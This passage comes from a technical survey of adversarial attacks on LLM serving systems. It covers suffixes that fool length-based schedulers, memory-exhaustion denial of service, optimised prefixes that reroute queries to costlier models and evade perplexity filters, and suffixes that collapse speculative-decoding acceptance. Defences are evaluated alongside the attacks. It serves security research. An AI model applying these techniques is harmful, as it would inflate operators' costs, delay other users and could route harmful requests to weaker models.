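For the scheduling tests, Dai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one graphics processor with TRAIL's scheduler. They ran five workloads, each containing 20 benign requests and 5 from the attacker, both with and without the suffixes. The server could process either 16 or 64 requests at a time.

With 16 slots, the attacker's requests finished 1.53 times faster on average and moved up about four and a half places in the finishing order. Benign requests moved back about one place each. Their average finishing time hardly changed, but 43 per cent finished later than before, and the 95th-percentile slowdown was a factor of 1.45.

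With 64 slots, the attacker's requests still finished 1.33 times faster, even though the server had more slots than requests and could run them all at once, so scheduling should have made little difference. The suffix probably also shortened the answers, and a shorter answer finishes sooner under any scheduler.

Further tests separated the two effects. The table gives the speedup of the attacker's requests at 16 slots, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The full attack's speedup is lower here than above because it comes from a separate batch of runs.

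| What the attacker changed | Speedup | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix and lower prediction | 1.43 | 0.99 to 1.88 |
| Suffix, with the original prediction | 1.18 | 0.93 to 1.43 |
| Lower prediction, with the original text | 1.10 | 1.01 to 1.19 |
| Suffix, on a first-come, first-served server | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.44 |
| Suffix and lower prediction, all answers 512 tokens long | 1.05 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

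A false prediction alone made the attacker's requests about 10 per cent faster. This is the only row whose interval excludes zero, so the scheduler does respond to the false prediction, but that response accounts for a minor part of the full speedup. About half of the full speedup remains on a server that makes no predictions.

These workloads probably understate what the attack could do on a busy server. With 25 requests and 16 slots, at most nine requests are waiting at once, so the attacker has few requests to overtake. The attacker gains so much in the worked example because the server runs one job at a time and every other job is ahead of the attacker's in the queue. Dai and colleagues did not test long queues, and the gain there is unknown.

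### The cost to the attacker's own answers

The attack seriously degrades the answers. Llama-3-8B's win rate on Alpaca fell from 84 to 23 per cent, even though its answers were almost as long as before. On UltraChat, the judge's average score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by 0.18 to 0.80 points. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed by less than four percentage points for three of the models and fell by nine for Mistral-7B.

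A gentler attack doesn't avoid the damage. Dai and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the prediction had fallen by 20, 40 or 60 tokens. Stopping at 40 tokens kept almost all of the speedup (1.50 instead of 1.53), as expected if only the order matters. But the win rate was 14 per cent, lower than for the full attack, and the other two stopping points did no better. They also added a term to the objective to keep the first word of the model's answer close to what it would have been. At a low weight the term made almost no difference, and at higher weights the suffixes raised the predicted length instead of lowering it.

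A user who wants a quick answer can more easily ask the model to be brief. When Dai and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B, its answers averaged between 315 and 345 tokens and its win rate rose to 90.5 per cent. JIL makes more sense for someone who needs a long answer early and can tolerate a worse one, or who only wants to delay other users.

### Floors and groups

Dai and colleagues tested two defences that change the prediction before the scheduler uses it. A floor raises every prediction below a minimum to that minimum. Grouping rounds every prediction up to a multiple of a fixed interval. The results below are for 16 slots, and each defence has its own baseline because the tests ran in separate batches.

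| Rule | Attacker's speedup | Benign requests delayed | Slowdown of benign requests, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1.43 | 37% | 1.35 |
| Floor of 80 tokens | 1.36 | 27% | 1.26 |
| Floor of 120 tokens | 1.20 | 59% | 1.22 |
| No grouping | 1.42 | 55% | 1.43 |
| Intervals of 32 tokens | 1.42 | 51% | 1.38 |
| Intervals of 64 tokens | 1.35 | 40% | 1.21 |
| Intervals of 128 tokens | 1.25 | 44% | 1.13 |

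The strictest version of each defence reduced the attacker's advantage the most. The share of benign requests delayed was 37 per cent in one baseline and 55 per cent in the other, even though both use the same settings, so much of the variation in this share between rules could be noise.

The remaining speedups, 1.20 and 1.25, are close to the 1.22 that the suffix gives on a first-come, first-served server. The strict rules seem to work by removing most of the differences between predictions. Predictions for requests without the suffix averaged about 105 tokens, so a floor of 120 or an interval of 128 gives many requests the same value. In these tests, this did not slow benign users' requests, which finished about 3 per cent faster with the floor of 120 when there was no attack. But the probe's ranking was nearly random, and discarding a good ranking would presumably slow benign requests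 more.

Neither rule would stop an attacker from overtaking long jobs. In the worked example, rounding up to multiples of 128 gives the benign jobs predictions of 128, 256 and 384. The attacker's prediction rises from 66 to 128, which ties it with the shortest benign job. If the tie goes to the earlier arrival, the attacker finishes at 500, still ahead of the other two benign jobs.

Counting the time a job has actually used, which is the remedy for cheating in feedback queues, would help more. If the scheduler pauses the attacker's job after its predicted 66 units and puts it behind the others, the benign jobs finish at 166, 366 and 666, each only 66 units late, and the attacker finishes at 1,000. Redshift similarly moves queries that have run too long out of its queue for short queries.

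TRAIL partly follows this approach, since it revises its predictions as the answer grows. Dai and colleagues found that the gap between the original and attacked predictions shrank from 95 tokens at the start to 45 after 64 generated tokens and 20 after 256. But TRAIL's limit on interruptions can make this correction come too late. In one set of runs the attacked predictions averaged about 15 tokens, so under the original rule TRAIL could no longer interrupt such a request after about 12 tokens, well before the revised prediction could lower its priority. Allowing later interruptions would fix this but would bring back the memory overhead that the limit was meant to avoid.

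### Overload without a false prediction

A server that makes no predictions about length can suffer delays far longer than any JIL caused. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, attacked the default version of vLLM, which serves requests in order of arrival. They first found that making the model write very long answers hardly affects other users, who waited only 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for their first token even when 50 to 75 per cent of requests were of this kind. A long answer occupies one place in the batch, and short requests keep passing through the others.

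The Fill and Squeeze attack targets the memory that holds the key-value caches. In the first phase, the attacker sends requests with long answers until the memory is almost full. The request at the head of the queue then doesn't fit, and all the requests behind it wait because vLLM doesn't let smaller ones go ahead. In the second phase, the attacker adds small requests that push the memory over its limit. The server has to evict a running request and later redo its work, which takes far more computation than the small request that caused the eviction.

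The attacker is an ordinary customer who can't see how full the memory is, but the pause between tokens grows as the memory fills. A small model trained on a similar machine estimates memory use from these pauses, so the attacker knows when to switch phases. With ordinary text prompts, the average wait for a first token rose by a factor of about 75 on Qwen3-8B, from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds, and about 742 on Gemma3-12B, from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds. The attacker's tokens cost less than a dollar in each case.

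The attack's effectiveness depends on the server's configuration. Wang and colleagues name several measures that weaken it, including per-customer memory quotas, hard limits on answer length, and letting small requests go ahead of one that doesn't fit. Spreading the model over eight GPUs left more free memory than the attacker could fill.

Fill and Squeeze causes no error in any trained part of the server, so it belongs to the non-learned baseline. JIL exploits a weakness that length prediction adds, because making a request look short gains an attacker nothing if the server ignores length. A scheduler with accurate predictions would put Fill and Squeeze's long requests at the back of the queue, which might make the memory harder to fill while other users have work waiting. Adding suffixes like JIL's could move those requests to the front again, but neither study tested this combination.

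## Routers that choose between language models

A router may choose which language model will answer a request before the request joins a server's queue. Companies use routers because the best models are expensive and many questions don't need them. A wrong prediction about which model a question needs can change both the cost and the quality of the answer.

In the usual design, a small trained model gives each query x a score S(x) for how much it needs the better model. The router compares the score with a threshold τ:

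weak model if S(x) < τ, strong model if S(x) ≥ τ

The "strong" model is better and more expensive than the "weak" one. The operator scores a sample of typical queries and sets τ so that the desired share of them goes to the strong model.

In *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), Shafran, Schuster and colleagues attacked four open-source routers that later studies have also used. All four learned from people's choices between two models' answers to the same query. The similarity router gives more weight to past queries that resemble the new one. The matrix-factorisation router turns the query and each model into lists of numbers and combines them to predict how well each model would do. The third router uses BERT, a small language model, as a classifier, and the fourth uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to grade the query's difficulty from 1 to 5.

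Routers make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that one router sent a whole set of simple maths questions to the strong model, along with 92 per cent of simple coding tasks, which suggests that it responds more to topic than to difficulty. A threshold set using one kind of query can also be wrong for another. When Shafran and colleagues set it using chatbot conversations, about 98 per cent of exam questions and maths problems went to the strong model.

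### What rerouting costs, and who pays

Suppose a service receives 1,000 queries and sends 20 per cent to a strong model that costs 1 cent per query and the rest to a weaker one that costs 0.05 cents. The bill is 200 × 1 + 800 × 0.05 = 240 cents. If an attack makes the service send every query to the strong model, the bill is 1,000 cents, about 4.2 times as much.

Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, give a general formula for what a router saves. If φ is the share of queries that go to the strong model and ρ is the ratio of the two prices, the router divides the cost of always using the strong model by

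ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ)

In the example this is 20 / (4 + 0.8), or about 4.2. Sending every query to the strong model cancels the saving, so the formula also gives the largest factor by which such an attack can multiply the bill. With a price ratio of 25, which Elbakoury and colleagues treat as representative of September 2026, and 5 per cent of queries normally going to the strong model, the factor is 11.4.

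One user can do only part of this damage. If a user sends 100 of the 1,000 queries and reroutes all of them, those queries cost 100 cents instead of 24, and the total rises from 240 to 316 cents.

Shafran and colleagues distinguish two motives. In cost inflation, the attacker wants the service to lose money and doesn't care about the answers. In arbitrage, the attacker wants the strong model's answers at the lower price. If the service above charges 0.4 cents per query, it normally earns 0.16 cents on each. A user who reroutes every query to the strong model pays 0.4 cents for answers that cost the service 1 cent, so the service loses 0.6 cents per query.

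The router's errors matter more for arbitrage than for running up the bill. Someone who only wants to run up the bill can ask questions that are actually hard, much as a database user can write a resource-intensive query without misleading the optimiser. An arbitrageur wants answers to particular questions, most of which the router would send to the weak model. Arbitrage also requires a price that doesn't depend on the model chosen. If a routing service charges its customers for whichever model answers, customers who reroute their own queries only raise their own bills. The likely victim is an application that pays for the models and charges its users a fixed price.

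### Control-plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues borrow the term "control plane" from networking for the part of a system that decides which language models to call. A query's inference flow is the list of resulting calls, each recorded as a pair of a model and its input. A router that picks one of two models produces a flow with a single pair. A cascade can produce several pairs, because it tries a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one if the answer seems inadequate.

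The operator's intentions take the form of a policy, which is a predicate, or yes-or-no test, over the flows for a series of queries. For a cost-saving router and q queries, the policy might be

P = 1 if (queries sent to the strong model) / q ≤ ε, and P = 0 otherwise

with ε = 0.2 in the example above. Control-plane integrity means that hostile users can't subvert the system's decisions about which models to call, so an attack succeeds when it makes P equal 0.

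An unconstrained attack, in which the attacker may send any queries that break the policy, is enough for cost inflation. Arbitrage requires a harder kind, an input-adaptation attack, in which the attacker must modify given queries so that the policy fails while keeping the queries or the strong model's answers close to the originals.

An attack on the router only has to make the router err, and the user's final answer should stay as good or get better. An ordinary adversarial example is meant to make the whole system's output wrong. The policy can also fail when honest users ask many hard questions, so a failure alone doesn't prove an attack.

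### Why asking for the better model fails

The simplest attack is to tell the router that the query is complex and needs a high-quality answer. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions, two of their own and two written by chatbots. None of them upgraded any queries (moved them from the weak model to the strong one) on the matrix-factorisation router. On maths problems, each of the four made that router send every query to the weak model, including those it would otherwise have sent to the strong one. One of the chatbots' instructions upgraded at least 98 per cent of queries on the BERT router, but no instruction worked on all the routers.

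A router scores text and is not trained to follow instructions. It scores an instruction like any other text, and the instruction may resemble easy queries as much as hard ones.

Imitating hard queries works better than asking the router for the stronger model. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, had a language model extract the common features of high-scoring queries and use them to write a readable introduction that can be added to any query. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, found that introductions made this way moved between 41 and 90 per cent of maths problems to the stronger model, depending on the router.

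### One prefix for every query

The attack by Shafran and colleagues searches for ten tokens that raise the router's score when placed before a query. At each step it tries random replacements for one token and keeps whichever version scores highest. The search needs only the router's scores, unlike the gradient-guided suffix search described in the opening section. The attacker can run it on the prefix alone and then reuse the result for every query. Finding a prefix took at most about half an hour on one graphics processor.

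Adding a query after the prefix often lowers the prefix's score, but the prefix alone scores so highly that the combination still tends to score above the original query. Zhang and colleagues looked at the Llama router's internal representations and found that simple queries with such prefixes lie closer to complex queries than to simple ones.

The table shows the share of queries bound for the weak model that the prefixes redirected to the strong model when the attacker had white-box access. Shafran and colleagues set the thresholds to send about half of all queries to the strong model before the attack.

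| Router | Open-ended questions | Multiple-choice questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama | 73% | 95% | 94% |

The prefix did not move any query from the stronger model to the weaker one, so an attacker can add it to every query without guessing which ones need it. Ten random tokens also upgraded between 6 and 97 per cent of queries, depending on the router and the benchmark, so some of the effect comes from adding strange text rather than from searching for an effective prefix.

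The attack didn't make the answers worse. On maths problems, where the strong model was much better than the weak one, accuracy rose from 44–50 per cent to 63–67 per cent. On the other two benchmarks, the models were about equally good and the scores barely changed. With GPT-4 as the strong model, maths accuracy rose from 62–68 per cent to 85–90 per cent. The answering model occasionally commented on the jumbled characters but still answered the question.

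The suffixes from JIL, the attack on schedulers, badly damaged the answers. These prefixes disturb the answers much less, possibly because they target a separate, smaller model, whereas JIL's search works through the first layers of the model that writes the answer.

### Routers the attacker can't inspect

Prefixes made for one open-source router upgraded 94 per cent of queries on that router and an average of 70 per cent on the others. On multiple-choice questions, the transfer rate ranged from 16 to 82 per cent depending on the pair of routers. Longer prefixes transferred better, and using 20 tokens raised the average to 81 per cent.

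In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried the same prefixes on three commercial routers, using 72 open-ended questions and no prior queries to the target.

- On Unify, the prefixes upgraded between 79 and 91 per cent of weak-model queries and raised the cost by a factor of 1.7.
- On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 prefixes sent every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold. The other 31 had no effect.
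- NotDiamond already sent 82 per cent of the questions to the strong model. The prefixes upgraded 15 to 21 per cent of the rest and downgraded a few others, so the net effect was small.

*Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by training a substitute on the target router's decisions. The attacker sees only which model the router picks, which routing services commonly disclose so that customers can check their bills. The attacker sends 120 queries and uses the router's choices to train the substitute, which combines several open-source routers with a small trainable one. Training also sets each router's weight in the combination. A gradient-guided search then finds a single suffix to add to every query. Because the gradients of different routers can differ greatly in size, the method rescales them so that no single router dominates the search. Without the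 rescaling, the attack's success rate against the matrix-factorisation router fell from 95 to 49 per cent.

The 120 queries to OpenRouter cost $0.98. The suffix raised the share of queries sent to the strong models from 27 to 74 per cent on average across six benchmarks. The cost per token rose by a factor of 2.7 on one benchmark and 2.9 on another. The gain in share was smaller on a set of short factual questions, where it rose from zero to 31 per cent, and on a set of difficult questions, where it rose from 57 to 61 per cent.

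Tang and colleagues also added OpenRouter suffixes to 50 questions for GPT-5, whose web interface chooses between quick and longer reasoning without disclosing the choice. A language model acting as judge preferred the answers to the altered questions 64 per cent of the time. With 50 questions, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. The wording of the answers also shifted towards the style GPT-5 uses when it reasons at length. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that the suffixes sometimes changed the route, but they don't show how often.

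### Filtering by perplexity

A defence has to cost much less than the strong model, or it cancels the saving. Having another language model judge or rephrase every query could remove many prefixes, but Shafran and colleagues consider this impractical because of the extra call. Perplexity is cheaper to compute. It measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

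perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text whose tokens each have a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Optimised prefixes look like gibberish, so they raise a query's perplexity. In one test on maths problems, a filter for queries with a perplexity above 55 blocked 97 per cent of the attacked queries and 3 per cent of the ordinary ones.

Shafran and colleagues then defeated their own filter by changing what the search maximises:

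S(c) − α × |perplexity(c) − ρ|

Here c is the prefix, ρ is the average perplexity of ordinary queries, and α sets the weight of the second term. Aiming for average perplexity works better than minimizing it, because unusually low perplexity would also stand out. In the same test, the filter now caught none of the attacked queries. Across the four routers and three benchmarks, the average upgrade rate fell from 94 to 81 per cent, so evading the filter makes the attack less effective, but not by much.

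Zhang and colleagues found that attackers often don't need this precaution. With the threshold set at the highest perplexity of any ordinary query in their data, about 224, the filter missed every readable introduction. It also missed every gibberish prefix on multiple-choice questions. Those questions are long and predictable, so the prefix raised their average perplexity only from about 27 to 74, whereas the average for open-ended questions rose from 49 to 331.

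### Watching users instead of queries

Shafran and colleagues also discuss, but did not test, a defense that looks for users whose queries go to the strong model unusually often. The router could give each user a separate threshold and adjust it to keep the share of that user's queries sent to the strong model steady. A prefix that raised all of a user's scores by the same amount would then have no lasting effect on that share, because the threshold would rise with the scores. The attacker could still choose which queries fill the permitted share, but the cost would stay bounded.

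This defence doesn't depend on recognising any particular attack, but it penalises honest users who have hard questions. It also works poorly for new users, about whom the router knows little, and an attacker can exploit that by opening many accounts. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto et al., 2026) points out that current monitoring frameworks omit records of routing decisions, which an operator would need to notice such users.

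### RerouteGuard

Zhang and colleagues' RerouteGuard is a small trained detector that checks queries before they reach the router. It compares each new query with four known ordinary ones and judges whether each pair is of the same kind. It blocks the query if it judges most pairs to be different. A check takes 0.009 seconds. The comparisons are essential, because a version that judged each query alone wrongly flagged more than 85 per cent of ordinary multiple-choice questions and maths problems.

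RerouteGuard's accuracy was between 99 and 100 per cent in tests with three kinds of attack and four sets of queries. The test prefixes were new, but they came from the same three methods as the training prefixes, so the tests are little evidence of how well the detector would work on prefixes from other methods.

RerouteGuard wrongly flags some legitimate complex queries. Zhang and colleagues give its average false positive rate as below 2.5 per cent in one place and below 4 per cent in another. They also tested about 11,400 queries that all four routers rated as complex, and RerouteGuard classified 96 per cent of them correctly. In the example at the start, that would mean blocking about 8 of the 200 queries that most need the strong model. Sending flagged queries to the weak model would be less harsh than blocking them, and the attacker would still gain nothing.

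Lotfi and colleagues object that detectors like this one have no certified robustness and that nobody has tested them against attackers who adapt, but Zhang and colleagues did test RerouteGuard this way. They modified two of the attacks to evade the detector as well as fool the router. The score-only attack never succeeded, although they tried only one weighting of its two goals. The gradient-based attack succeeded between 26 and 32 per cent of the time, compared with 86 to 99 per cent without the detector. RerouteGuard thus makes the attack harder but does not stop an attacker with white-box access to the detector.

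Combining routers gives no such protection. When Zhang and colleagues let the four open-source routers vote on each query, the attacks still succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time, because prefixes that fool one router usually fool the others.

### Which designs hold up better

Lin and colleagues concluded that routers built on neural networks are the most vulnerable, with attack success rates of up to 72.77 per cent, and that the similarity router, which has no trained parameters, is the most robust. Lotfi and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to treat the choice of router as a security decision. But Shafran and colleagues upgraded at least 90 per cent of queries on the same similarity router, and Zhang and colleagues upgraded close to 90 per cent or more with the same kind of prefix.

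Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies measure. Lin and colleagues introduced a measure of how far an attack moves the router's score. A router can look robust by the size of this shift even when the attack changes most of its decisions. In Zhang and colleagues' test on maths problems, the prefixes moved the similarity router's score by only 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 87 for the matrix factorisation router. Yet they upgraded 90 per cent of queries on the similarity router and 99 per cent on the matrix factorisation router. The similarity router gives almost all queries nearly the same score, so a tiny shift is enough to cross the threshold.

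Tang and colleagues tested newer router designs. The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, shows the net share of weak-model queries that the suffix moved to a strong model. This measure accounts for routers sending different shares of queries to the weak model before the attack.

| Router | Strong-model share before | After | Weak-model queries moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40% | 89% | 82% |
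| Matrix factorisation | 56% | 95% | 89% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 94% | 79% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 87% | 64% |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 74% | 64% |
| P2L | 67% | 74% | 21% |

P2L, which predicts a ranking of the available models for each prompt, held up best by a wide margin. Its design may be more robust, or the attacker's substitute may just have been a poor imitation of P2L. Tang and colleagues also ran Lin and colleagues' gradient-based white-box attack, which left P2L's strong-model share at 67 per cent. That points towards a more robust design, although the white-box attack was also weaker than the new suffixes on every other router in the table. A stock phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning raised P2L's share to 74 per cent, the same as the optimised suffix, so the optimisation added nothing there.

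The ranking changes again if the attacker wants queries sent to the weak model. Zhang and colleagues found matrix factorisation the easiest router to push that way, although it was the hardest to push towards the strong model on multiple-choice questions. Prefixes lowered its accuracy on maths problems from 38 to 15 per cent. Users have little reason to do this to their own queries, so the attacker would have to intercept other people's, and anyone able to do that could cause more serious harm than rerouting. Rerouting can also make a system less safe, because a weaker model may answer harmful requests that the stronger one would refuse.

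Shafran and colleagues see no reason to expect routers with fixed rules to be more robust than trained ones. A rule that sent long queries to the strong model would be easier to fool than any router in the table. A rule based on something users can't rewrite, such as their paid subscription, would resist these attacks, but it wouldn't separate easy questions from hard ones.

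## Speculative decoding, where a small model drafts for a large one

A router saves money by letting a weaker model answer some requests. Speculative decoding instead uses a weak model to draft tokens on every request, and the large model checks each token, so the user gets the large model's answer sooner. The small model's mistakes slow decoding, so an attacker who causes more of them can remove much of the speedup.

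*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) independently introduced the method, which made large models two to three times faster. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses it in several products, including the AI Overviews in its search engine. vLLM and other common servers include it.

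### From draft to answer

A language model normally makes one full pass through its parameters for every token it generates. Reading the parameters from memory takes up much of the time for each pass, so a pass over six tokens can take hardly longer than a pass over one. The model can't generate six tokens at once, because each depends on the ones before it, but it can check several at once if something else proposes them.

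1. A small model, the drafter, writes the next few tokens, say five, one after another.
2. The large model processes all five in a single pass. This gives its own probabilities for each of the five positions and for the position after them.
3. The server goes through the draft in order. If the drafter gave token x the probability q(x) and the large model gives it p(x), the server accepts the token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
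4. At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement at random, with each token's chance proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If it accepts all five tokens, it adds a sixth from the large model's probabilities. Then the drafter starts again.

Suppose there are three possible tokens, A, B and C. The drafter gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the large model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The server always accepts B and C, and it accepts A with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, so it outputs A half the time, as the large model would. It rejects the other drafts of A, which make up a fifth of all drafts. The large model's probability exceeds the drafter's by 0.1 for both B and C, so the server replaces half of the rejected drafts with B and half with C. This raises B from 0.2 to 0.3 and C from 0.1 to 0.2, so all three tokens have exactly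 the large model's probabilities.

The chance that the server accepts a drafted token is the overlap between the two distributions:

expected acceptance = sum over x of min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV(p, q)

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences |p(x) − q(x)|. Here it is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so the expected acceptance is 0.8. With greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token, the server accepts a drafted token if it is also the large model's most likely token.

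Some drafters are separate small models. Medusa and Hydra instead attach small prediction heads to the large model, and the EAGLE family predicts from the large model's hidden states. Prompt lookup has no trained drafter. It searches the text for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and copies what came after it.

### Exact answers, uncertain speed

Leviathan and colleagues prove that speculative decoding produces each output with the same probability as the large model alone, whatever the drafter proposes. An attacker who misleads only the drafter therefore can't change how likely each answer is, just as a bad prediction in a learned index can't make a lookup return the wrong record.

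This guarantee applies only to the answers that the same prompt produces with and without drafting. It doesn't cover the effect of a suffix added by an attacker, because the large model also processes the suffix, which may change its probabilities. Decoding speed isn't guaranteed either.

The proof also assumes correct code. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of bug that break the guarantee. For example, a service may forbid the model to stop before a minimum length. In llama-cpp-python, a library for running language models, the code enforcing such a rule counted drafted tokens that the large model hadn't yet accepted, so it lifted the ban too early. Some systems deliberately give up exactness by accepting drafted tokens more freely to gain speed. Zhang and colleagues found that this makes attacks on the model's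 safety training succeed much more often, even when its scores on ordinary tasks hardly fall.

### The price of a rejected draft

If the server accepts each drafted token with the same probability α, independently of the others, the average number of tokens per large-model pass with k drafted tokens is

1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − α)

The first term is the token that the large model always supplies. The second is the chance that the first drafted token is accepted, the third is the chance that the first two are accepted, and so on. With five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 0.8, each pass of the large model yields about 3.69 tokens on average, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 271 passes. If an attack lowers the acceptance rate to 0.5, each pass yields about 1.97 tokens and the same answer takes about 508 passes. Without drafting, it would take 1,000 passes.

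Drafting takes time as well. If one step of the drafter takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, the speed-up over ordinary decoding is the number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + kc. In Leviathan and colleagues' experiments, c was always below 0.05. At c = 0.05, the attack in the example lowers the speed-up from 2.95 to 1.58. At c = 0.2, it lowers the speed-up from 1.84 to 0.98, which is slightly slower than decoding without a drafter.

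The damage is limited because every pass of the large model yields at least one token, so the model never makes more passes than it would without drafting. When c is 0.05 and the server rejects every draft, generation takes only 25 per cent longer than ordinary decoding. An attacker can mostly just remove the time saved by drafting, as with the PGM-index, whose worst case is also bounded.

This limit is less reassuring on a busy server. Each pass in the example processes six positions, so at an acceptance of 0.5 the large model processes about three positions for every token it writes, compared with 1.6 at an acceptance of 0.8 and one without drafting. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time while the processor is waiting for memory, but it adds more when the processor is already working on many requests at once. Speed also varies considerably without an attacker. Liu, Yu and colleagues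 (2026) studied the method on vLLM in *Speculative Decoding* and found that checking takes most of the time, and that the number of accepted tokens differs markedly between requests, datasets and positions in an answer.

### Mistletoe, ADSD and Speedbump

Three groups published attacks on this mechanism in 2026, all of which use a gradient-guided search to find an adversarial suffix. The attacks in *Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) and *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are designed to slow the server while keeping the answers intact. The second of these is called ADSD. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) presents an attack called Speedbump in two versions, P and D, which by default ignore answer quality.

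| Attack | What the search increases | Access needed for the search | Suffix | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistletoe | The large model's surprise at drafted tokens | White-box | 20 tokens, a new one for every prompt | At the end of the prompt |
| ADSD | The drafter's overconfidence | White-box, both models | 5 tokens, one for all prompts | After the marker that opens the model's turn |
| Speedbump-P | Early rejection, estimated from the large model's probabilities for the drafted tokens | White-box to the large model, plus the drafted tokens | 20 tokens, one per task | Inside the text that an application inserts into its prompt |
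| Speedbump-D | Early rejection, estimated from the overlap of the two distributions | White-box, both models | 20 tokens, one per task | As for Speedbump-P |

Mistletoe maximises the average of −log p(x) over the drafted tokens, which grows as the large model finds them less likely. ADSD instead uses the asymmetry of the acceptance rule. The server never rejects a token to which the drafter gave too little probability, so only overconfidence helps the attacker, and the search maximises

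sum over x of q(x) × max(0, log q(x) − log p(x))

Speedbump minimises the expected number of accepted tokens. If a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are the chances of accepting each drafted token once the server has accepted all the earlier ones, that number is

a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃ + …

For three draft tokens with acceptance chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the expected number accepted is 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.504, or about 2.1. Lowering the last chance to 0.1 reduces the sum only to about 1.7, but lowering the first to 0.1 reduces it to about 0.24, because a token counts only if all the earlier ones are accepted. The attacker therefore gains most by causing rejections early in the draft.

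Mistletoe and ADSD also restrict how much the suffix may change the large model's predictions. Both measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. ADSD subtracts the divergence from the objective. Mistletoe removes the part of each search step that would increase the divergence, then rejects any suffix that exceeds a fixed limit. Mistletoe's limits are loose, ranging from 5 to 15 depending on the dataset. A divergence of 5 means that the tokens the large model would normally have written become about 150 times less likely, as a geometric average.

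The placements imply different attackers. Speedbump suits someone who publishes a news article that other people's software will summarise. The publisher never uses the summarising service, and the service's operator pays for the extra computing. Mistletoe suits a customer who wants to burden the service with their own requests. ADSD's position is harder to reach, since a chat service normally adds the marker itself, after everything the user has written. An attacker would need a service that lets customers write the beginning of the model's answer or submit the raw prompt.

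### Measured slowdowns

Wang and colleagues tested ADSD on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a half-billion-parameter drafter that proposed ten tokens at a time. The average time per answer rose by 62.3 per cent, from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds, and accuracy fell from 0.821 to 0.802. Accepted tokens per pass fell from 6.03 to 3.68.

The reported times in seconds are doubtful, because multiplying them by the reported speed gives more than 2,000 tokens per answer, although the test capped answers at 512. The relative slowdown is more believable, because the reported speed fell from 81 to 52 tokens per second, which makes each token take 56 per cent longer. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the time rose by 142 per cent but the speed fell by only 31 per cent, so much of that slowdown must come from longer answers rather than rejected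 drafts.

Mistletoe cut the average speed-up by 48 to 52 per cent on three datasets, with Vicuna models from 2023, but it cut the number of tokens per pass by only 27 to 29 per cent. Tokens per pass is the more reliable measure here, because several of the speed-ups reported without an attack are larger than the number of tokens per pass (in one case, a speed-up of 3.26 with 2.48 tokens per pass). That should be impossible unless the ordinary decoding used for comparison was slower than it needed to be.

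Jones and colleagues tested the widest range of drafters: a separate small model, Medusa, Hydra, three versions of EAGLE, and prompt lookup. The table gives average losses for Vicuna-13B with greedy decoding. Speedbump-D needs the drafter's probabilities, so its averages leave out prompt lookup.

| Task | Speed-up lost, Speedbump-P | Speed-up lost, Speedbump-D | Task score lost, Speedbump-P | Task score lost, Speedbump-D |
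|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 18.0% | 19.9% | 39.1% | 38.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.2% | 9.8% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 36.8% | 14.0% | 47.7% | 18.5% |

In the strongest case, EAGLE-3 on news summaries, tokens per pass fell from 5.68 to 1.77, so the large model needed 3.2 times as many passes. Even then, the server ran 1.42 times as fast as with ordinary decoding. No average in the greedy tests fell below the speed of ordinary decoding, though a few individual suffixes did, the lowest at 0.96 times that speed. When the model sampled its tokens at random, three averages fell below ordinary speed. Speedbump-P reduced EAGLE-3 to 0.96 times ordinary speed on summaries, and the separate drafter to 0.98 on maths and 0.90 on summaries.

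Prompt lookup, which has no trained drafter, lost about as much as the other methods, falling from 2.12 to 1.27 tokens per pass on summaries. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on a trained drafter. Any method of guessing ahead becomes less effective if the attacker can make the large model's text hard to guess.

### What random suffixes do

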